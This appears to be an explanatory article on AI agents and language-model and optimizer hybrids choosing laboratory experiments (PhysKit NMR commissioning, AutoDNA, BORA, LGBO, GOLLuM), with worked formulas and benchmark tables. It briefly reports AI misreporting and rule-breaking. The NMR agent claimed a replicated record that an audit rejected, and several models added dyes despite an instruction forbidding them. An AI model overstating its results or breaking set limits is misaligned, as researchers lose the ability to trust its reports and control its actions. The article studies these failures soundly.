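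Before such an instrument can measure anything, someone has to commission it by finding the right frequencies and calibrating the pulses that drive the diamond and the sample. Reed and colleagues gave an agent 36 hours to do this. They told it the sample, the type of diamond and the limits it had to respect, and gave it an eight-step protocol that fixed the order of the tasks. The protocol contained no settings, so the agent had to find them itself.

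PhysKit, the group's software and written instructions for agents, organized the work as a loop:

1. The agent reads the goal, the rules and the records of earlier experiments, then proposes a new one.
2. Ordinary code rejects the proposal if a setting is missing or outside its allowed range.
3. The laboratory's existing control program receives the request as a file, runs the experiment and returns the data as another file.
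4. After a check on data quality, a fixed program scores the experiment if it counts towards the final goal.
5. The agent interprets the outcome and records what it learned.

The written records guard against errors like GPT-5.1's at Liverpool, where it lost track of its own best recipe. PhysKit stores the current best result on disk, with a label for how thoroughly it has been verified, and a script prevents a refuted result from replacing it. PhysKit also saves the code, settings and data behind each experiment so people can rerun the analysis. Because requests and results are files, either program can crash and restart without losing them.

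The agent ran 151 experiments unattended in 20.8 hours. It detected the first hydrogen signal after 61 minutes and confirmed it 12 minutes later with a control experiment. By 3.2 hours, it had finished the calibrations and begun its first scored measurement. Reed and colleagues estimate that the same job takes an expert about ten hours of focused attention, or several days with automated sweeps of one setting at a time. They did not run a conventional optimizer. They report only one campaign on this instrument, so it is unknown how much a second run would differ.

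### The frozen metric

A frozen metric is a measure of success that people approve before a campaign and that the agent cannot change. In PhysKit, the program that computes the score is tested on known cases, then locked along with the goal. This prevents an agent from improving its score by changing either one, but the formula must also be hard to exploit.

The NMR campaign rewarded precise measurements of the hydrogen frequency. Each scored experiment took n blocks of data over T hours. Write e for the average uncertainty expected from noise within a block, and s for the scatter actually observed between blocks. The score was

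score = 1/(σ√T), with σ = max(e, s)/√n

Suppose an experiment takes four blocks in a quarter of an hour and e is 3 Hz. If the instrument drifts and s is 6 Hz, σ is 3 Hz and the score is 0.67. If the four blocks happen to agree closely and s is 1 Hz, the formula uses e instead, so σ is 1.5 Hz and the score is 1.33. A formula based on scatter alone would have given this run a score of 4. Taking four times as many blocks would halve σ but double √T, so longer runs don't automatically score higher.

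The dye-mixing agent had repeated mixtures, which gave it more chances at a favourable reading, and this formula removes much but not all of the reward for doing so. The NMR agent raised its score from 0.74 to 2.51, which corresponds to an uncertainty of 0.97 Hz in a ten-minute run. It claimed to have replicated this record, but an independent audit rescored all 34 scored experiments from the raw data and rejected the claim, because the record was the best of ten runs at identical settings. The median uncertainty of those ten runs was 1.47 Hz, which is a better guide to the instrument's performance.

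The audit also questioned the agent's decision to stop. The score kept rising as the agent lengthened the spacing between pulses from 6 to 15 milliseconds, the longest it tried. The agent nevertheless declared its search complete after 17 hours, and the researchers ended the campaign with 15 hours of the budget unused. The agent had spent much of its last five hours investigating the cause of the instrument's drift, without a conclusive result. Simple code could have caught the oversight by checking whether the best setting lay at the edge of the tested range.

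### Where people helped

Nobody corrected the agent during the NMR campaign. People contributed mainly beforehand, by building the instrument, writing the protocol, and setting the limits and the metric. The researchers had to help the agent during other campaigns in the same paper. In a six-day search for a microwave device, they twice corrected it on the physics.

A researcher's suggestion had a large effect in another campaign, a simulated search for pulse sequences that protect quantum sensors from disturbances. The score was −ln(1 − F), where F measures how well a sequence preserves the sensor's state, so each additional point means the error, 1 − F, is 2.7 times smaller. After 14 experiments, the agent was stuck at 15.77. The researcher told it to consult the literature, and it reached 17.96, an error about nine times smaller.

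The same search shows that a frozen metric, though impossible to tamper with, can still leave out something that matters in the laboratory. The highest-scoring sequence reached 19.49, but it did worse than a published sequence once the simulation included random differences between neighbouring spins, which real materials have. Another sequence scored only 16.17 but beat the published one in every test. The agent had reported the top sequence's weakness because the researchers required extra robustness tests alongside the main score.

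### AutoDNA

At Ginkgo, people wrote the robot protocols. AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* on 4 November 2026, gives that job to agents as well. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026) explains that AutoDNA's agents search the literature, choose reagents, plan the protocol, write the control code and analyse the results. According to IT之家's *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置*, the agents can handle many machines because each instrument comes with a plain-language description of what it can do and a standard way to call it from code. Other software checks the programs, tracks the state of the instruments and schedules their use.

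In its longest demonstration, AutoDNA used 11,382 instrument operations to store digital data in DNA and read it back without error. Success is unusually easy to judge here, by comparing the recovered file with the original. According to a summary on the website Freedom Bunker, the system also matched expert-optimized yields in DNA synthesis, ran concurrent protocols 3.2 times faster, and identified a known cancer mutation. People still restock the reagents and maintain the machines. These results show that agents can carry out long protocols in a laboratory prepared for them, which is a different skill from choosing the most informative next experiment.

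### When failure is cheap

A language model could be given wide control of the protein and NMR campaigns because most bad choices did little damage. A laboratory with a single irreplaceable sample, such as tissue from one patient, would lack most of the conditions that allowed this.

| Condition | Protein recipes | NMR commissioning | One irreplaceable sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, replaceable samples | 20 microlitres per well | Less than a nanolitre of water | Missing: the sample may be small, but nobody can replace it |
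| Many tests | 78 recipes per plate, four times each | One test at a time, about eight minutes each | Missing if the test consumes the sample |
| Cheap failures | A wasted plate | A few lost minutes, as long as the limits protect the instrument | Missing: one mistake can end the campaign |
| A fixed measure of success | Cost per gram | The frozen score | Still possible, but people must test it on other material |

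At the prices used for the record recipe, the ingredients cost about three cents per well and about $10 per full plate, excluding plastic and machine time, so the two flawed plates hardly mattered. If an experiment depended on one irreplaceable sample, an error rate of one in 240 would mean a one-in-240 chance of losing everything at each step that could destroy it. The average loss is the same fraction in both cases, but the protein campaign could continue after a failure.

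Learning from experiments also uses up material. A 100-microlitre tissue extract would fill five of Ginkgo's wells, enough to test one recipe four times. GPT-5's first round tested 7,502 recipes, and only during that round did the team discover how poorly the robots dispensed some of the liquids.

A failed experiment wastes little only if somebody notices the failure. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, gradual drift, contamination and sample mix-ups as persistent problems in biology. The controls and repeated wells on each Ginkgo plate could expose many of these. Without them, a mix-up could distort every later round, wasting far more than one plate.

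A laboratory with a precious sample could still let an agent commission the NMR spectrometer on water, then have a person approve the final settings before the real sample goes in. The limits for that sample might need to be tighter than those for water, even though the measurement doesn't consume it. In the Maryland campaign, the microwave pumping that strengthened the signal appeared to change the temperature at the diamond. This didn't harm a drop of water, but it might damage a fragile protein.

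## BORA: switching between the optimizer and the language model

In the protein and NMR campaigns, a language model proposed every experiment. BORA, the Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant, splits that job between a language model and a conventional optimizer. Before each step, ordinary code checks how uncertain the surrogate model is and whether progress has stalled, then selects which of the two will choose the next experiment. *Language-Based Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant (BORA)*, by Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues at the University of Liverpool (2025), gives the rule in enough detail to work through by hand. The peer-reviewed version appeared at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI.

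### The switching rule

A person starts a campaign by filling in an experiment card with the goal, the variables, their bounds and any constraints. The language model uses the card to propose five starting experiments. A Gaussian process then learns from their results and from every later result, whether the language model or the optimizer proposed the experiment.

By default, the optimizer chooses one experiment at a time, picking the setting with the highest expected improvement. BORA uses the language model only when two conditions hold at the same time.

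The first is a plateau, meaning that none of the last m steps raised the best result by 5% or more. The starting value of m is 2√d, rounded up, where d is the number of variables. With ten variables, m starts at 7.

The second condition concerns uncertainty. Before the campaign, the code picks 5,000 settings at random and keeps them as monitoring points. Write s for the average standard deviation at these points now, and S for the highest standard deviation that any of them has had so far. The rule is then:

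- If there is no plateau, or s is below 0.3S, the optimizer chooses the next experiment.
- If there is a plateau and s is above 0.5S, the language model proposes experiments of its own.
- If there is a plateau and s lies between the two thresholds, the optimizer lists five candidates and the language model picks two of them.

The language model's suggestions are meant to help while the surrogate model has little information about the search space. Once the surrogate has mapped the space, the optimizer should be able to choose experiments without them. Cissé and colleagues found the 30% and 50% thresholds by trial and error.

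The code checks that the language model's proposals are in the right format, stay within the limits and don't repeat earlier experiments. After three failed attempts, the optimizer chooses the experiments for that step instead. Once the experiments have run, the code applies the rule again. If the language model's proposals have raised the best result by 5%, the plateau is over and the optimizer resumes.

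The value of m also changes, according to how well the language model has done. Let y be the best result before it stepped in, and r the best of its new results minus y. Its score is

score = 1 if r > 0, otherwise 1/(1 + e^(−r/|y|))

Trust, T, is the average of the last three scores, with 0.9 as an opening entry. After each intervention, the code replaces m with

m − ⌊15 × (new T − old T)⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. It keeps m between zero and three times its starting value. Falling trust therefore makes the language model wait longer for its next turn.

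### A worked example

Suppose a campaign with ten variables has reached a hydrogen rate of 12 micromoles per hour, and S is 4. The thresholds for s are then 1.2 and 2.0.

| Situation | s | Who chooses | Best new result | Score | New T | New m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No 5% gain in 7 steps | 2.4 | The language model proposes | 10.8 | 0.475 | 0.69 | 11 |
| No 5% gain in 11 steps | 1.7 | The language model picks from the optimizer's five | 15 | 1 | 0.79 | 10 |
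| No 5% gain in the next 10 steps | 1.0 | The optimizer | – | – | 0.79 | 10 |

In the first row, r is −1.2, so r/|y| is −0.1 and the score is 1/(1 + e^0.1) = 0.475. The average of this score and the initial trust of 0.9 is 0.6875, so trust changes by −0.2125. Multiplying that change by 15 gives −3.19, which rounds down to −4, so m rises from 7 to 11. In the last row, the campaign has stalled again, but the uncertainty is below 1.2, so the optimizer continues without the language model.

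In the example, one failure lengthened the wait by four steps, while one success shortened it by only one, partly because the code always rounds down. Two successes at the start would not shorten it at all. The code would also count seven consecutive gains of 4% as a plateau, even though together they would raise the best result by 32%.

The trust score hardly distinguishes bad proposals from terrible ones. A recipe that matches the best hydrogen rate scores 0.5, and one that makes no hydrogen scores 0.27. The score does not separately account for recipes that break the vial.

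### First tests

Cissé and colleagues first tested BORA with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, on six simulated problems. They limited each campaign to 105 experiments and repeated it ten times. They compared BORA with plain Bayesian optimization, random choice, and several methods that start from an expert's guess. BORA did best overall, but its lead over the strongest competitor, ColaBO, was not statistically significant (p = 0.20).

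BORA's win on the Levy function, a standard mathematical test, has little bearing on laboratories. The function has its maximum where all ten variables, which range from −10 to 10, equal 1. The language model tends to begin with special points such as all zeros, and BORA almost always found the maximum within its starting experiments.

Adding the optimizer to GPT-4o-mini clearly helped. On the hydrogen problem, the language model alone did well at first but then stalled, and BORA's best result was up to 67% higher. Language model charges for all 60 BORA campaigns totaled about $5.

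### The convergence theorem

The supplement to *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* proves that BORA eventually becomes ordinary Bayesian optimization. For any fraction β between 0 and 1, with probability 1, s stays below βS after some finite step. With β = 0.3, the rule picks the optimizer at every step from then on, so the optimizer's convergence guarantee also applies to BORA.

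The theorem assumes that the search space is bounded and includes its edges, and that the true result changes at a limited rate as the settings change. It also requires a Gaussian process with a fixed prior and a kernel from a class that includes the common ones, and expected improvement as the acquisition function. The proof also assumes that the optimizer gets enough turns.

Given these assumptions, expected improvement eventually samples arbitrarily close to every point in the search space. The uncertainty at each monitoring point then shrinks towards zero, and so does the average uncertainty, s. Since S is a record high and cannot fall, the ratio of s to S also approaches zero and eventually stays below 0.3.

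Some of these assumptions don't hold in real campaigns. Software usually re-estimates the kernel's parameters from the data, and according to the supplement, expected improvement can then fail to converge unless somebody modifies it. With a noisy instrument, also according to the supplement, s approaches the standard deviation of the noise instead of zero. It then drops below 0.3S only if that standard deviation is less than 0.3S.

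For a campaign of a few dozen experiments, the larger problem is that the theorem doesn't specify when the handover happens. Dividing the range of each of ten variables in half makes 1,024 regions, and 50 experiments leave at least 95% of them untested. In the BORA hydrogen run that Cissé and colleagues plotted, the average uncertainty rose during the campaign because the language model kept intervening. Choosing experiments at random would also eventually come arbitrarily close to the best setting, so this kind of guarantee doesn't distinguish good methods from poor ones.

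The theorem does not rule out dangerous experiments. Its proof relies on the optimizer eventually sampling close to every point, including the dangerous ones.

### Five newer models

In *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, the group then ran BORA with five more capable language models, four from OpenAI and one from Google. All five are reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering.

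The main test was a simulation of the hydrogen reaction that Burger and colleagues had studied with a mobile robot. A recipe combines a solid photocatalyst with up to nine liquids: three dyes, two bases, two surfactants, salt and the amino acid cysteine. There are about 98 million possible recipes, and the best one yields 28.37 micromoles of hydrogen per hour. Each campaign had 15 batches of ten experiments, and the language model chose the first five batches. The group ran every campaign 20 times.

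The table gives the average best rate after 150 experiments and, in brackets, the number of runs that found the best possible recipe. The study's tables are inconsistent on whether the o4-mini hybrid found that recipe once or never.

| Language model | Hybrid after 25 experiments | Hybrid after 150 | Language model alone after 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.5 | 20.2 (0 or 1) | 19.6 (0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.3 | 20.7 (2) | Not reported |
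| GPT-5-mini | 12.5 | 21.5 (0) | 21.2 (1) |
| GPT-5 | 7.5 | 25.1 (9) | 21.3 (1) |
| o3 | 10.5 | 25.3 (4) | 26.2 (9) |

The optimizer alone averaged 0.6 after 25 experiments and 11.6 after 150, and never found the best recipe. It started from 50 random recipes, most of which made almost no hydrogen. To test whether this start explained the low final average, the group gave the optimizer and o3 the same 50 starting recipes, spread evenly over the search space. The optimizer still averaged only 12.0, while o3 alone made better choices after the same start and reached 24.6.

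Part of the reason is that o3 could treat the dyes as a group. All three reduce the hydrogen rate, and o3 could drop them all after a few bad results. The optimizer had to learn the effect of each dye separately, because nothing in its data marked them as related.

However, the baseline was again a fairly basic optimizer. With batches of ten, a version called SAAS, which assumes only a few variables matter, did better than the standard optimizer but worse than the hybrids. With one experiment at a time, SAAS did much worse than the standard optimizer, averaging 9.8 against 19.1. A laboratory could not have known in advance which version to use.

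The second problem was a simulated game of pétanque, in which a player throws a ball at a target 50 metres away. The program sets seven variables, including the angles, speed, spin and mass of the ball. A perfect throw scores 100, and the score falls exponentially with the ball's distance from the target.

| Method | Average best score after 150 throws | Standard deviation | Miss that would give this score |
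|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer alone | 52.6 | 26.8 | 3.2 m |
| o4-mini hybrid | 94.1 | 11.7 | 30 cm |
| o3 hybrid | 98.2 | 2.8 | 9 cm |
| GPT-5 hybrid | 99.2 | 0.9 | 4 cm |
| o3 alone | 99.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 cm |

Unlike the optimizer, the language models can use knowledge of the physics of a thrown ball. In seven of its 20 best throws, GPT-5 chose the heaviest ball allowed and no spin. Air resistance barely affects a heavy ball, and without spin there is no sideways or upward lift, so the problem becomes a textbook one. The optimizer also did poorly because good throws occupy a tiny part of the search space. Near the best throw, changing the speed by a tenth of a metre per second lowers the score by more than a point.

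The group reported computing time and electricity use only for GPT-5 working alone. A campaign of 150 experiments took 75 minutes and an estimated 1,045 watt-hours, about as much electricity as a microwave oven uses in an hour. A fume hood uses about 25 times as much in a day. The hybrid should need fewer calls to the language model, since the optimizer takes some of the turns.

### Smaller batches

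With smaller batches, a program gets results more often and can use them to choose the next experiments. The group tested this on the hydrogen problem with a fixed total of 150 experiments. The last three columns give the average best rate, with the number of successful runs out of 20 in brackets.

| Batch size | Starting experiments | Batches after the start | Optimizer alone | o3 alone | o3 hybrid |
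|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 11.6 (0) | 26.2 (9) | 25.3 (4) |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 16.6 (0) | 26.3 (12) | Not reported |
| 3 | 15 | 45 | 18.4 (0) | 26.6 (13) | Not reported |
| 1 | 30 | 120 | 19.1 (0) | 27.0 (15) | 24.9 (2) |

The optimizer improved by 7.5 micromoles per hour between the first row and the last, far more than chance would explain. The average for o3 alone rose by only 0.8, less than the uncertainty in the difference. But the number of o3's runs that found the best recipe rose at every step, from 9 to 15, so o3 probably benefited too.

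But the starting phase changed along with the batch size. The optimizer tested 50 random recipes in the first row and only 15 in the third. Some of its improvement must come from wasting fewer experiments at the start, and the study does not separate the two effects. To separate them, the group would have to keep the starting experiments the same and change only the size of the later batches.

Small batches also take more time. A robot that processes 16 vials together, like the one at Liverpool, would be mostly empty if it ran one recipe at a time. The group points out that running experiments one at a time suits a program better than it suits people, who cannot reconsider the plan 120 times.

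### When the language model did better alone

BORA is meant to outperform the optimizer and the language model it combines. It did so with GPT-5, finding the best recipe in nine runs, while GPT-5 alone found it in one. With o3, the model alone did slightly better than the hybrid in batches of ten, though the difference in averages could be chance. With one experiment at a time, o3 alone did clearly better, finding the best recipe in 15 runs while the hybrid found it in two.

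The switching rule may explain this result. It gives the optimizer every turn unless progress has stalled, which makes sense if the optimizer is the stronger of the two. In the o3 hybrid, many of the optimizer's recipes made almost no hydrogen, and each one used up an experiment that o3 might have used better. BORA keeps a trust score for the language model but none for the optimizer, so the rule can't adjust when the optimizer performs poorly. A fairer version would score both and give more turns to whichever had recently found more improvements.

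The optimizer was of some use to o3. In one hybrid run that the group describes in detail, o3's opening batches reached a rate of 9.09, and the optimizer's first few recipes raised it to 15.71. The optimizer produced four of the seven improvements in that run, and o3 produced three.

The contrast with GPT-4o-mini, which stalled without the optimizer, suggests that the best division of control depends on the language model. However, the available tools also changed between the two studies. The newer models could search the web, run Python and look up their earlier hypotheses, and o3 used Python to calculate how strongly each ingredient correlated with the hydrogen rate. These tools may account for part of the improvement.

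Laboratories might also want a hybrid so that the optimizer can correct the language model's mistaken beliefs, but here it did so only partly. When the group attached Burger and colleagues' 2020 paper to the prompt, the GPT-5 hybrid started much faster, averaging 18.5 after 25 experiments instead of 7.5. But it finished at 21.8 instead of 25.1, and no run found the best recipe. This was probably because the paper mentions that Burger's group dropped salt after finding that it helped only a little. The best simulated recipe contains salt, and the hybrid's best recipes contained about a third as much with the paper attached as without it.

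Deliberately bad advice, such as adding dyes, lowered the o3 hybrid's average from 25.3 to 20.8. The hybrid at least partly recovered in 19 of the 20 runs as the results came in. The group also tried good advice with one small error, which put the best amount of photocatalyst above 4 milligrams when it was exactly 4. The average hardly changed, but the number of runs that found the best recipe fell from four to two.

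### What the simulations leave out

Neither study used a robot to run experiments. For the hydrogen problem, the group fitted a Gaussian process to more than 1,000 real measurements and used its predictions in place of new experimental results. These predictions vary more smoothly than real chemistry, which should, if anything, favor an optimizer that also uses a Gaussian process. The solar panel and sugar beet problems in the first BORA study were simulations too, although Cissé and colleagues list them under real-world applications.

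The language models may also have been trained on text about the hydrogen reaction, and in some runs they found the 2020 paper through a web search. This probably didn't decide the outcome. The hybrid did about as well in the runs where GPT-5 followed an instruction not to search as it did in the others. Attaching the paper also produced a large early gain, which suggests that GPT-5 had not already learned its details.

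The simulated results had no noise, and BORA's rule may work less well on noisy measurements. Suppose the best recipe so far has a true rate of 20 but was measured at 22 by chance. If the language model then finds a recipe with a true rate of 21.5, and it is measured correctly, the code records a failure. Trust in the language model falls, and the campaign appears to be stuck although it has improved. A reading that is too high can also give a worthless proposal a perfect score. As with the dyes, remeasuring any apparent record would limit both errors.

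Failed runs were also cheap. One GPT-5 hybrid run ended at 12.77, about half the average, after the language model produced the false conclusion that adding a base was harmful. In a Gemini run that ended at 9.25, the language model never produced a valid set of starting recipes, so the software used random ones instead. These runs were outliers among the 20 simulated, but a laboratory with material for only one campaign could get a similar result. The group's later live experiment used GPT-5.1 without a conventional optimizer, so it did not test the switching rule on real equipment.

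None of the simulated recipes could hurt anyone. The group's closest test of a prohibition was an instruction never to add dyes, which applied only to the language model's own choices. GPT-5 followed it throughout every run, o3 in two runs out of ten, and o4-mini in none. Adding a dye only lowered the rate of hydrogen production. If an ingredient were hazardous, recipes from both the language model and the optimizer would need a deterministic check.

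## LGBO and GOLLuM: language model knowledge inside the optimizer

BORA's switching rule gives some steps to the language model and others to the optimizer. Two other hybrids leave the choice of experiment with the optimizer at every step and use the language model to change its predictions. In LGBO, short for LLM-Guided Bayesian Optimization, the language model names a promising region, and ordinary code raises the surrogate model's predictions there. In GOLLuM, short for Gaussian Process Optimized LLMs, the language model only converts descriptions of experiments into coordinates, which a Gaussian process uses to make its predictions.

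### Advice as a shift of the mean

In *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that language models are better at pointing to a promising region than at making precise comparisons. Before each experiment, LGBO sends the language model the problem's background, the limits, the results so far, and the model's reasoning from the previous round. The model returns a region, given as a lower and an upper limit for each variable, and a confidence c between 0 and 1. It can also return a single point, which the code treats as a small region around that point.

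The code then places grid points x_g in the region and changes the mean prediction m(x) at every setting x to

m(x) + λ Σ a_g k(x, x_g), with λ = c/S

Here a_g is the weight of a grid point, and k(x, x_g) is the covariance that the Gaussian process currently assigns to the results at x and x_g. S is its standard deviation for the weighted average result over the region. The sum equals r × s × S, where s is the standard deviation at x and r is the correlation between the result at x and the regional average. S therefore cancels, which leaves

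new mean = m + c × r × s

Advice can thus raise a prediction by at most one standard deviation. It has little effect on settings that are unlike those in the region, or whose results the optimizer can already predict well. The standard deviations stay the same, and the acquisition function ranks the settings as usual.

Suppose the best yield so far is 60%, and the choice is between settings C and D, whose results are uncorrelated. The language model recommends D with a confidence of 0.8. If all the weight is on D itself, r is 1 and D's mean rises by 0.8 × 10 = 8 points.

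| Setting | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 58 | 6 | 1.53 |
| D, without advice | 52 | 10 | 1.20 |
| D, with advice | 60 | 10 | 3.99 |

The optimizer would have picked C, but with the advice it picks D.

LGBO gives the language model no way to advise against a setting. In the first section's example, the optimizer preferred the uncertain setting B (expected improvement 3.8) to the well-understood setting A (2.2). If the language model correctly predicted that B's solvent would spoil the catalyst, it could only recommend A. Since A's standard deviation is 2 points, a confidence of 0.8 would raise A's score to 3.6, and the laboratory would still run B. It would run A only if the model's confidence were above about 0.9.

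### Overruling wrong advice

Now suppose the advice was wrong, and D and all the settings near it yield 45%. The optimizer tests D and measures 45%. If the measurement has no noise, D's standard deviation falls to zero, and advice can no longer raise the prediction for D. But the language model can recommend an untested neighbour of D with the same confidence as before. The table shows the neighbour's score if the results at any two settings in this area have a correlation of 0.5.

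| Results of 45% so far | Neighbour's mean | Standard deviation | Mean with advice | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 10 | 60 | 3.99 |
| 1 | 48.5 | 8.7 | 55.4 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 47.3 | 8.2 | 53.9 | 1.07 |

C still scores 1.53, so the optimizer moves on to C after two contrary results. The number of contrary results needed depends heavily on the correlation. If the correlation were 0.2, each failure would reveal less about the next setting, and by the same calculation the optimizer would switch to C only after the eleventh contrary result. That could be half the experiments in a small campaign.

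The language model could shorten this by becoming less confident. With a correlation of 0.5, one bad result would be enough if the model then lowered its confidence to 0.6. However, LGBO's prompt discourages this by instructing the model to side with background knowledge when it conflicts with the results, and to treat the results only as weak evidence. Yuan and colleagues want to keep the model from staying close to its best result so far, as GPT-5.1 did at Liverpool. But correcting wrong advice then depends mostly on the Gaussian process. A laboratory could add a rule in ordinary code that halves c whenever a recommended experiment's result falls below the optimizer's prediction.

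### What the guarantee covers

Yuan and colleagues prove a limit on the cost of bad advice. Their theorem concerns regret, which is how far each experiment falls short of the best possible result, added up over T experiments. With high probability,

regret ≤ √(8T × β(B) × γ)

Here γ measures how much T experiments can reveal about the search space. B is a bound on how much and how abruptly the true results vary, and β increases with B. Misleading advice adds the size of its shift, measured on the same scale, to B. Without measurement noise, the limit on regret is proportional to B, so a misleading shift as large as B would double the limit. Advice that points in the right direction can lower it.

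Like BORA's convergence theorem, this one requires a bounded search space and a suitable kernel. It also assumes that extreme measurement errors are rare, that the optimizer uses the upper confidence bound, and that the language model gives one piece of advice at the start and never changes it. In practice, LGBO requests new advice every round, uses a form of expected improvement, and re-estimates the kernel from the data. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed advice is a simplification, but argue that a well-informed model tends to keep recommending similar regions.

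The proof of the lower limit for good advice also assumes that the strength of the shift is set by how well the advice matches the truth. Nobody knows this during a campaign, so LGBO has to use the model's stated confidence instead. Yuan and colleagues call the method "provably safe", but the theorem limits only lost performance and, like BORA's, does not rule out dangerous experiments.

### Benchmarks and battery electrolytes

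*Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* first tests LGBO on four sets of recorded data: drug-carrying lipid nanoparticles, 3D-printed structures, concrete mixes, and the settings of a liquid chromatography instrument. It compares LGBO with plain Bayesian optimization and with LLAMBO, an earlier hybrid in which a language model suggests starting points and later candidates. Each method ran five times, starting each run with two experiments. LGBO had the best final results on all four datasets, although LLAMBO was slightly ahead early on with the concrete mixes. Plain Bayesian optimization also did reasonably well on the 3D-printed structures, which have only four variables.

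LGBO and LLAMBO started from settings the language model suggested, while the plain optimizer started from evenly spread ones. The researchers removed this difference in a further test on the chromatography data, where LGBO also started from evenly spread settings. They then replaced the model's regions with random ones of the same size and confidence. The random regions slowed the search, so LGBO's advantage on this dataset came from what the model recommended, not just from a head start or from shifting the mean.

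The model may have memorized some of the data, which had been public for years. The researchers write that, to prevent this, they did not reveal task-specific objectives in their prompts. But their appendix describes a prompt that includes the experimental background and the objectives.

A live test on electrolytes for an iron–chromium flow battery reduces this concern, since no benchmark dataset existed for the problem. This type of battery stores energy in liquids that contain dissolved iron and chromium salts. The optimizer varied the ingredient concentrations, and the researchers combined measurements such as viscosity and conductivity into one score. LGBO passed 90% of the best observed value by the sixth round, while plain Bayesian optimization and LLAMBO needed more than ten rounds.

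The paper generally uses five repeat runs and reports less variation between LGBO's runs, but it does not give a separate number for the battery test. The 90% threshold is also hard to interpret for a combined score. If the poorest electrolyte scored 0.8 and the best 1.0, for instance, a score of 0.9 would be only halfway up the range.

### GOLLuM: training the two models together

As MacKnight and colleagues point out, a laboratory cannot know in advance which numerical description of the ingredients will suit its reaction. *GOLLuM* (Ranković and Schwaller, 2025) instead describes each experiment in a standard text template. A language model turns the text into an embedding, and the Gaussian process treats experiments with nearby embeddings as similar.

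An embedding from an ordinary language model may place two recipes close together because their descriptions are alike, even if their yields differ. Gupta and colleagues' linear bandit had to work with embeddings of this fixed kind. GOLLuM adjusts them during the campaign by training a small set of added weights in the language model together with the Gaussian process. The training maximizes the marginal likelihood, a measure of how well the Gaussian process accounts for the results so far:

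L = −½(yᵀK⁻¹y + log|K| + n log 2π)

Here y is the list of n results, measured from their mean, and K is the matrix of covariances between them. The first term penalizes a Gaussian process that fits the results poorly, and the second penalizes one so flexible that it could fit almost anything.

If two recipes have unrelated embeddings and each result is scaled to have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0 and the first two terms add up to 2, whether the results are 1 and 1 or 1 and −1. If the embeddings are closer and the correlation is 0.8, the sum is 0.09 for equal results and 8.98 for opposite ones. A lower sum means a higher likelihood, so training moves the embeddings of recipes with similar yields together and those of recipes with different yields apart.

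Ranković and Schwaller tested GOLLuM on Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, using recorded yields for five products. In 50 rounds it found 43% of the top 5% of reactions by yield, compared with 24% when the embeddings were fixed. Each product had about 790 reactions on average, so GOLLuM found roughly 17 of the best 40 instead of 9 or 10.

A later version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2026. It covers 23 benchmark tasks, and every run began with ten poor results, according to *An AI capable of doubt can optimize scientific discovery*, from EPFL, the Swiss university where the two researchers work. With a budget of 50 experiments, 36.3% of the conditions GOLLuM tested (about 18) were in the top 5%, compared with 29.7% (about 15) for Bayesian optimization with expert-designed descriptions. GOLLuM also matched traditional methods with over 40% fewer experiments.

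The researchers used the same GOLLuM configuration for every task, which matters because a laboratory with a new reaction has no earlier data for tuning. EPFL also reports that language models choosing experiments directly had failure rates from 10% to around 80%. The failures were invented chemical structures, repeated conditions, and suggestions outside the permitted search space. *Large Language Models as Generative Bayesian Policies* describes a related design that trains a Gaussian process on a language model's embeddings but also has the language model generate candidates.

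### Is GOLLuM's uncertainty calibrated?

A surrogate model is well calibrated if its standard deviations match the size of its errors. When the errors follow a bell curve, about 68% of results should fall within one standard deviation of the prediction and 95% within two. Ranković and Schwaller report that joint training improves calibration, but EPFL's account does not include a figure for the improvement.

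An optimizer can find good reactions even if its standard deviations are wrong. When Ranković and Schwaller compared 14 fixed ways of describing the reactions, the success of the search depended less on how accurately the Gaussian process predicted yields than on how smooth a curve it could fit to them. A model with many adjustable weights may also be overconfident when it learns from only 50 results.

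A laboratory can check calibration by saving the prediction and standard deviation before each experiment. Of 50 results, about 34 should fall within one standard deviation of the prediction and 47 or 48 within two. The check should use settings chosen at random, because an optimizer favours settings whose predictions happen to be too high.

### Choosing the strategy and ranking candidates

A language model can also guide a search without altering the optimizer's predictions. Jenewein, Habib Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *AI-guided high-throughput discovery of iridium- and ruthenium-free palladium-oxide catalysts*, used one to look for catalysts that help split water into hydrogen and oxygen. In acidic equipment, the oxygen-producing half of the reaction normally relies on iridium or ruthenium, both scarce. For each round, surrogate models predicted how active and durable the untested metal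 oxides would be. The language model chose the acquisition strategy and adjusted how much that strategy explored. The strategy then ranked the candidates, and the language model picked from the top of the list. People reviewed its choices, especially early on.

The campaign tested 2,942 catalysts made from 26 elements. The most durable was palladium oxide with traces of indium and manganese. Its overpotential, the extra voltage the reaction needs beyond the theoretical minimum, stayed below 0.5 volts for over 1,000 hours. The overpotential of plain palladium oxide rose above 0.5 volts after about 200 hours.

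To see what the selection method contributed, Jenewein and colleagues replayed the search on the recorded results ten times for each method. The full system improved the trade-off between activity and durability faster than any single strategy. Bayesian optimization with a fixed strategy did about as well as random choice, and a language model choosing without a surrogate did worse than random. However, the recorded catalysts came from the system's own campaign, so many of them were from areas it had explored. The researchers also did not isolate the language model's contribution by testing a version that switched strategies at random or by a simple rule.

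In another simulated test, each method proposed combinations of three elements until one contained palladium. The table shows how many combinations each method needed to succeed in at least 90% of runs.

| Method | Combinations needed |
|---|---|
| Active search, which looks for rare high performers | 10 |
| Full system with a language model | 11 |
| Bayesian optimization with a fixed strategy | 18 |
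| Random choice | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone, with feedback | More than 50; found palladium in 5 of 20 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone, without feedback | More than 50; found palladium in none of 20 runs |

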